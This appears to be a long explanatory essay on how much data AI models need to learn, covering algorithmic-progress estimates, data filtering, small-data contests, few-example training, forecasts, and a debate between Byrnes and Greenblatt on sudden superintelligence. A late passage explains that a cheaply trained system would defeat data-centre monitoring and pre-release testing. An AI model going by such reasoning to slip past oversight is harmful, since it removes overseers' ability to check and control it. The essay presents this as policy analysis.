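F is the number of calculations, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the training recipe. If a better recipe raises b by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 using three generations of Meta's Llama models, which they chose because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

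The figure is very rough, mainly because k is uncertain. Using only the k from Llama 2 gives a gain of about fourfold, while using only the k from Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. The full range is 1 to 50. Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites twofold to sixfold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models catching up to a capability level that others have already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold.

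None of these estimates measures how much data training uses. Training compute depends on the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer who cuts parameters thirtyfold and uses five times as many tokens cuts compute sixfold. If the smaller model is equally capable, this is a full year's progress by Ho and colleagues' measure, even though data use rose fivefold.

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed better. Epoch AI describes a study that attributes most of the gains in computing efficiency since older kinds of network to just two changes, one of which was this shift to smaller models trained on more data.

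In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of recent growth in capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a social media post that 机器之心 also covers that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. Both statements are about computing. Kaplan adds that computing may still be the most important resource for research, because companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A training run can therefore use little computing partly because the company has already used a lot to make its data.

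The published results show each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More text, larger models and better learning methods would all lower the loss, and nobody can separate their effects without token counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it.

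Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect much of the recent progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but 机器之心 gives their scores on Anthropic's capability index as 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which also requires data. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for it.

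### How much of the progress is better data?

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the gains from newer training text with those from newer recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the study took one public recipe and one public collection of text. It trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years and compared their results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10^19 calculations, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing would have, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

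If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or just under twofold a year. That is far below the sixfold estimate, but Patel and Han left out the later stages of training, and their largest compute budget was millions of times smaller than the 10^26 calculations McCandlish mentions.

Whether the 12-fold gain counts as data efficiency depends on if one counts only the text used for training or all the text collected to find it. For a model of fixed size, using one-twelfth of the compute means training on one-twelfth of the tokens, so the model does reach the same score from fewer samples. It does so because the samples are better, not because the model is better at learning. Finding those samples required developers to collect more text. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The developers of the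 2025 collection started from scrapes of the whole internet and trained a separate program to pick out the text that improves models.

Filtering is of little use in a new domain with forty examples, because there are too few to discard any. The 3.7-fold gain from better training recipes, about 24% a year, is closer to an improvement in the learner itself.

Patel and Han suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of junk along with the useful text. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show. Both points make it risky to apply their ratio to leading models.

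Still, other evidence points the same way. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more than nearly all recent changes to the algorithms. Epoch AI finds the case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computing. The 3% excludes the computing used to train the teacher, whose training data DistilBERT has indirectly used.

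Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a sixfold improvement. Epoch AI suggests that some improvements save more computing in larger training runs. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If so, developers who only scaled up their training runs would appear to be inventing better methods every year.

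### More computing on the same text

Researchers have to hold the training data fixed to find out whether the learner is improving. They have started doing this because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of human-written text.

The cheapest method is to read the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the value of repetition:

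effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Each repeat is worth slightly less than the one before.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much fresh text, but training on it forty times is only as good as training once on fifteen times as much. This limits how strictly a developer can usefully filter text. Under the formula, keeping the best 1% of a collection and training on it a hundred times works less well than keeping the best 10% and training on it ten times, unless the best 1% is much better.

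Different training settings can raise this ceiling, as Kim and colleagues showed with their fivefold saving. Part of the saving came from averaging the predictions of several models. This helps because separately trained models pick up different accidental patterns from the text, which partly cancel out. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model, eight times smaller than the group, to imitate it, and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. They also used the approach to further train an already pretrained model on a limited supply of mathematical text, where it needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training. This result is more relevant to new domains, because the mathematical text is a kind of adaptation data.

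The open contest Slowrun has pushed this further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks, with ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each together matching what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

That is 180 parameters for every token of text, whereas a compute-optimal model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens. The same ratio on a 40-trillion-token collection would take about 7,000 trillion parameters, roughly 70 times the number of connections in the brain. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that their smaller gain would persist with more data, but nobody has shown that a tenfold gain is affordable near the size of a leading model. The methods look more useful where text is scarce,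 as with a rare language or one company's records.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model how words relate within a document, but not how documents relate to each other. Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in the training text and trained a model to write the second from the first. They then had it write many new documents and trained on these together with the originals. With a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens, this improved the model more than repeating the originals did, and gave roughly half the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

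This process adds no outside knowledge, so the gain must come from information in the text that ordinary training failed to extract. This is strong evidence that standard pretraining wastes data, though the process recovers only part of the wasted information.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on data containing no language. The data consisted of grids of cells in which each cell keeps changing according to its neighbours, under a rule set by a small random neural network. Every sequence has its own rule, so the model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. After 164 million tokens, the model moved on to ordinary text. The first stage helped it reach a given loss up to 1.6 times faster and made it up to 6% better at predicting language by the end. The gain is modest,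 but the data takes very little compute to generate, and it trains the model to infer a rule from context, which it must do in an unfamiliar domain.

### Learning from as many words as a child

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that started in 2023, limits training data to roughly what a child might hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models that can inform research on how children learn. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants may train on the words up to ten times, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit the amount of computation.

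Most of the best entries replace or supplement next-word prediction with another training method. Edman and Fraser won the language-task ranking of the 10-million-word track in 2025 with a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. Their version hides words more often if the model still predicts them poorly. Charpentier and Samuel, who won in 2024, combined masking with next-word prediction. Masking probably suits small collections of text because different words can be hidden on each pass, so a repeated sentence gives the model new words to predict.

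These models are impressive at grammar. A common test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "the cats annoy Tim", than to an incorrect one, such as "the cats annoys Tim". The organisers reported in 2023 that the winning entries, trained on at most 100 million words, outscored models trained on trillions. Knowledge of the world is much harder to learn from so little text. EWoK tests whether a model can infer, for example, that a person who is left of a tree has the tree on their right, and the small models do only slightly better than guessing. In 2024, no entry that used images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline.

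*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes the Chinese version of the contest, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues won with *What a baby language model generalizes and what it must memorize*. The distinction between generalizing and memorizing may explain the gap between grammar and knowledge. A child's 10 million words contain hundreds of thousands of examples of the rule for plural verbs, but may mention only once that whales breathe air.

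The comparison with children is also loose. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the words in the first contest's collections were the kind children encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 contest, adds a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, which should show whether the winning methods depend on English. The organisers also found in 2024 that entries scored higher the more computing they used. As in Slowrun, part of the progress comes from using more computing to make up for limited data.

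### A thousand examples, or one

After pretraining, a model can improve substantially with very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning written by Google's Gemini. They selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on them. This raised the model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 16, and training on 1,000 random ones gave 11. Careful selection therefore made most of the data unnecessary for fine-tuning, although the researchers still had to collect all 59,000 questions to select from.

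In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model on a single problem. They had it attempt the problem repeatedly and rewarded correct answers. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems.

However, the one problem gave the model far more than one sample, because the model made a huge number of attempts at it, and each attempt with its reward is a piece of experience. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the gain came from giving answers in the format that the marking software expected. The remaining gain was 8.6 percentage points, which is still remarkable for one problem.

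Reinforcement learning usually needs so many attempts because a reward of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit. An error message or a critique carries far more. GEPA, a method by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), has a language model read records of its own attempts, write down what went wrong, and revise its instructions, without changing its weights. It beat a standard reinforcement learning method by up to 20 percentage points, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. SDPO, the method that Epoch AI's two models failed to match, uses such feedback to update the weights. The model processes its failed attempt again together with the feedback, then learns to make the same predictions without the feedback.

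### New ability, or ability brought out?

Many researchers doubt that a model learns much from so few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully written answers, and it became a capable assistant. They concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that the examples mainly teach it what style to use.

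The most serious challenge to the single-problem result comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a related model at random. Its score on the same 500 problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 26.0 from training on one problem and 29.1 from training on many problems with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other companies, which suggests that the effect depends on a model's pretraining data.

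*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that were previously out of reach. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given hundreds. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

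Reinforcement learning can sometimes overcome this limit. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. But the training used about 136,000 problems.

So a handful of examples is enough to bring out an ability the model already has, while building a new one still seems to take thousands. The difference hardly matters to a company that wants a model to do something pretraining has prepared it for, and collecting a thousand good examples is a sensible first step. In a domain that pretraining missed, there is little ability to bring out, which would explain why Chargeishvili needed thousands of examples for FORM. A simple check is to let the model try each problem a few hundred times before any further training. If it never succeeds, a small set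 of examples will probably not be enough.

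## How is the ability likely to develop?

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI. It thought an AI might finish a game, but only after exploring much more than a person needs to. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all levels in fewer actions than the median player. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The original prediction still holds only for brute-force programs.

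### Forecasts and their record

Most forecasts of overall AI progress have also been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but several were still far too low.

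| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
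| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

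ARC-AGI-3 scores followed a similar course. The best score rose almost sixteenfold, from 0.5% in March to 7.8% in early July. Going from 7.8% to 100% takes only a thirteenfold increase, so much of the proportional growth happened while the scores still looked negligible. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the Foundation's study of 160 game runs by two models that scored below 1%. Even if the study identified the models' errors correctly, it did not show how long those errors would last.

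The forecasts in the table are only weak evidence about few-sample generalisation. They concern mathematics and programming, where software can often check answers and companies train their models heavily. Models could have beaten all four forecasts by training on more data, without becoming better at learning. None of the forecasts covered how many examples a model would need to learn an unfamiliar job. The Foundation's prediction about action efficiency is more relevant, but it is only one prediction and concerns short games with fixed rules.

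Some well-known forecasts about jobs have erred in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 predictions, five of which had been settled by August. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four misses included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

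Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet. AI has therefore tended to pass tests sooner than people expected, without changing the economy as fast. This could be because models adapt slowly to each workplace, but also because employers are cautious or regulations slow adoption.

### More of the same training

Some expect larger models and broader reinforcement learning to keep reducing the data needed to adapt to a new domain. In March 2025, Todd predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. A commenter on an essay by Steven Byrnes expects smarter AIs to eventually match people at everything, without purpose-built training for tasks where people don't need it.

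The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence for this view, because general models learned to play unfamiliar games in very few moves. The view would be hard to defend if later models scored higher on tests but still needed as many examples as earlier models to learn an unfamiliar job.

### A new way of learning

Others think that current methods will not be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to twenty years away.

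Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, said that large-scale pretraining had stopped improving true generalisation. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that AGI still required new ideas. Higher scores in 2026 cast some doubt on Chollet's claim but don't refute it, because the improvement may have come mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than pretraining.

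Byrnes (2025) predicts in *Foom and doom 1* that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter objects that almost no human could pass this test either. Byrnes replies that the test is an example of how much AI still can't do, not a definition of AGI.

Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools, comparable to a search engine or a programming environment, rather than become autonomous researchers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against this. Byrnes had used that problem to illustrate how an important idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, and a language model then did much of the work of solving it. But a mathematician guided the model, and Lean could check every step.

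The case that Sutskever, Chollet and Byrnes make for a new method would be much weaker if a language model trained with current methods could learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks of ordinary work and remember what it had learned. This would be a less demanding test than founding a billion-dollar company.

### Preparing for every job

If training covers enough domains, few-sample generalisation could matter less even if AI doesn't get better at it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. Its developers might collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, fine-tune the AI on them, and build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, although no human owner learns this way. Byrnes points out that such preparation is often slow or expensive, and is impossible if the data doesn't exist.

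A commenter replies that it doesn't matter how an AI acquires a skill if the process is quick and cheap. The commenter thinks people would also prepare this thoroughly if many others could use what one person learned. Byrnes agrees that the method would make little difference to the speed of AI progress if preparation were always quick, cheap and possible. They therefore disagree about how much time and money it takes to prepare for each new job. Both could fall a lot as AI takes over more of the work of writing examples and building simulations.

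Coverage would look less promising if the cost of each additional skill stayed the same, or if companies still needed people for work at which their models scored as well as experts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel offers to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, mainly because AI will make them more productive. Higher demand would not show that coverage had failed, but it would be evidence against the idea that covering the common tasks of a job is enough to replace the people who do it.

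### Leaving it to automated researchers

According to Patel, the AI companies plan to have automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether this will work and criticises both those who dismiss the idea and those who assume that "God pops out the other end".

Epoch AI's research experiment was a small test of this plan, because its two models failed to match SDPO, a human-designed method for learning more from each attempt. If newer models that are otherwise excellent at research engineering keep failing in this way, that would be serious evidence against the plan.

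The plan uses coverage to train an AI researcher, then relies on that researcher to find the new learning method that Sutskever and Byrnes consider necessary. If it succeeds, those who expect a new method and those who expect current methods to be enough will both have been partly right.

### Learning after release

Today's language models usually keep the same weights after release, so they have to store what they learn on the job in notes or other files. Researchers are trying to make learning last, but many existing tests can't show whether they have succeeded. Lenton and colleagues point out that most tests present each problem only once, so a memorised answer looks the same as a skill. In tests based on office work or programming, an apparent gain may also come from drawing out what the model learned in pretraining.

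Lenton and colleagues found that updating a small model's weights helped it with new puzzle rules in their own test, Continual-ARC, while notes and saved programs made little or no difference. They also had one system learn from two or four users at once, each working on different puzzles. With more users, the training data was more varied and the model generalised better to rules that nobody had shown it.

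This could give AI an advantage no employee has, because a company could combine the experience of millions of users in a single set of weights. The method is not ready for that. It worked only when a stronger model showed the small one what to do, and the strongest models have no better model to learn from. Also, the users' tasks were grid puzzles, whereas a company would have to combine confidential work from competing customers without leaking it.

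Keeping a good record may still help within a single long task. Faisal (2026), in Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's first prize for a research paper. Their method gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions and lets it search that record with code.

### World models outside games

Astra builds its own world models when it can run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This worked because the game follows exact rules that a short program can express.

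Some parts of the real world can also be described this compactly. Case and Danger adapted their puzzle solver, AlexNot, to find differential equations, which describe how fast something changes given its current state. The adapted program rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. People can read and check the resulting models, and the method requires no pretraining.

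Rediscovery is easier than discovery, though, because the researchers know that a short equation exists. Nobody knows of a short equation for how a sales team or a hospital ward behaves. A learned model like Dreamer 4's seems more suitable for these, but it needs a lot of recorded experience, which a new domain lacks.

### Research on learning from less

Several groups work on data efficiency directly. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with program search. mvakde, an independent researcher who calls sample efficiency the most important problem in AI, is trying to find the limits of today's methods before looking for new ones. Each training run of mvakde's puzzle solver costs 67 cents, so testing ideas is cheap. Interest is also growing. ARC Prize's paper contest drew 90 entries in 2025 and, as Faisal reports, 708 in 2026.

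Early success at this kind of research may be hard to recognise. Byrnes notes that a new kind of AI will attract little attention or money until it can do something language models can't, and language models can do a great deal. A system that learns from far less data but knows very little could therefore seem unimpressive for years.

### From weak to superhuman

How AI becomes more sample-efficient could determine how much warning people get. If each generation of language models needs a little less data to adapt to a new domain, companies and governments can watch the ability develop. Byrnes expects a much more sudden improvement.

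Byrnes concludes from the human brain that there is a fairly simple method of learning that nobody has discovered yet. The brain's folded outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes that it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and people used the same brain design that had served them on the African savannah to develop farming, science and rockets.

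Byrnes argues that reaching human level takes most of the effort. Language models get human knowledge easily by imitating text, but imitation also limits how far they can go beyond that knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to build its own understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing itself. If it could get as far as people have, there would be no obvious reason for it to stop there.

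Byrnes's estimates are extreme. Byrnes thinks it would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, puts the research at millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks about one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI.

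The resulting system might need to spend a day reading and experimenting to learn a subject such as cryptocurrency, but it would then understand the subject better than any human expert. This would be an extreme form of few-sample generalisation. It would also weaken two common safeguards. Monitoring large data centres would achieve little because tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and a test before release would not show what the system could learn the following week.

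### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, who built the 2024 puzzle solver that wrote thousands of programs, replied to Byrnes that he also expects fast progress, over six months to a few years, with some chance that it takes about a decade. But he thinks progress would be much more gradual than Byrnes expects and would begin on very large computers.

The first objection is that a weaker version of the new method would come before the finished one, and developers would combine it with language models. Byrnes answers that weaker versions may exist for years without doing anything language models can't do, and that the 30 person-years begin only once the new method can do something they can't. Another commenter argues that evolution proceeds by small, useful steps, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. A reply compares this to copying a steam engine piece by piece,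 which may produce nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt also doubts that a simple method would be quick to perfect, because the core of a modern language model took years of research to develop, even though one could explain it in about 30 pages. Byrnes expects the neuroscience literature to speed up the work, because once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up the details in some 100,000 existing papers. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

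Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could mix imitation of human data into almost any method, which would produce useful results earlier and smooth out progress. Byrnes thinks it would get in the way, because when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would not help her learn. Greenblatt replies that language models gain much more from human data than the ability to repeat it, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better in many other contexts.

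The most concrete objection is about computing. Greenblatt expects early versions to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and thinks closing that gap would take a while. On this view, somebody with a large cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

AlphaZero, Byrnes's own example, gives a rough idea of the distance. By Greenblatt's estimate, each tenfold increase in computing moved it up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman one about 7.5, so the climb would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems match the best people. At that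 rate, the same climb would take about 38,000 times as much:

10^((7.5 − 2) / 1.2) ≈ 38,000

Byrnes would instead compare language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which were already decent players when a better method overtook them. Greenblatt points out that this comparison implies that language models will already have automated much human work when the new method overtakes them, and that the new method will win by using enormous computing power rather than being developed by a small team with one graphics card.

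Greenblatt's argument about computing is stronger than Byrnes's. Byrnes bases the graphics-card estimate on opinions about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. Known ways of learning from less data also tend to use more computing, as the Slowrun contest and world models both show. If the next method follows this pattern, it will appear first in large data centres, where it is easier to notice. The brain is a counterexample, since it learns from little data on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how to copy it. Neither writer has much evidence about how much work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence.

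### Signs to watch

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will require inventing new ideas, not just applying known ones. ARC Prize thinks AI showed in 2026 that it can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, which leaves open whether it can find the right problem or concept to begin with.

A high score would be important, but it would not directly measure sample efficiency. Byrnes observes that people often do things nobody has done before, so there are no samples to count. A different test could compare how much an AI and a person learn from the same material. Scores from the first few weeks will be the most informative, because developers will not yet have had time to train on similar tasks.

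Other signs would measure learning more directly:

| Sign | What to measure | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation data per new job | Expert examples and practice tasks needed to reach a fixed standard, for each generation of models | At least hundreds of experts per skill, by Patel's account |
| Improvement with practice | Results on the first and thirtieth attempts at an unfamiliar, complicated task | No clear improvement in the models Epoch AI tested |
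| Learning that lasts | Savings on new tasks compared with a copy that forgets everything | 29% for a small model with a stronger teacher |
| Transfer to uncheckable work | Blind expert ratings of teaching or legal advice after training only on mathematics and code | Mixed results, from studies of much weaker models |
| Computing needed by a new method | The size of the first system to do something language models can't | No such system yet |

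The amount of data needed to adapt a model to each new job is the most useful of these, and companies could measure it without revealing their methods. They could invent a firm with its own products, rules and past decisions, so that no model could have seen it in training. Each model would then learn the job from 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and experts would mark its work on new cases. Repeating this with a new firm for each generation of models would produce a series of learning curves. If each generation's curve rose faster than the last, current training would be making models better learners in at least one kind of work.

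Transfer to uncheckable work is harder to measure because experts often disagree and can be swayed by fluent writing. It would help to compare models with human newcomers who studied the same material, and to have experts mark both sets of work without knowing which was which. It would also help to measure the work's effects where possible, such as whether pupils still understand a lesson a month later.
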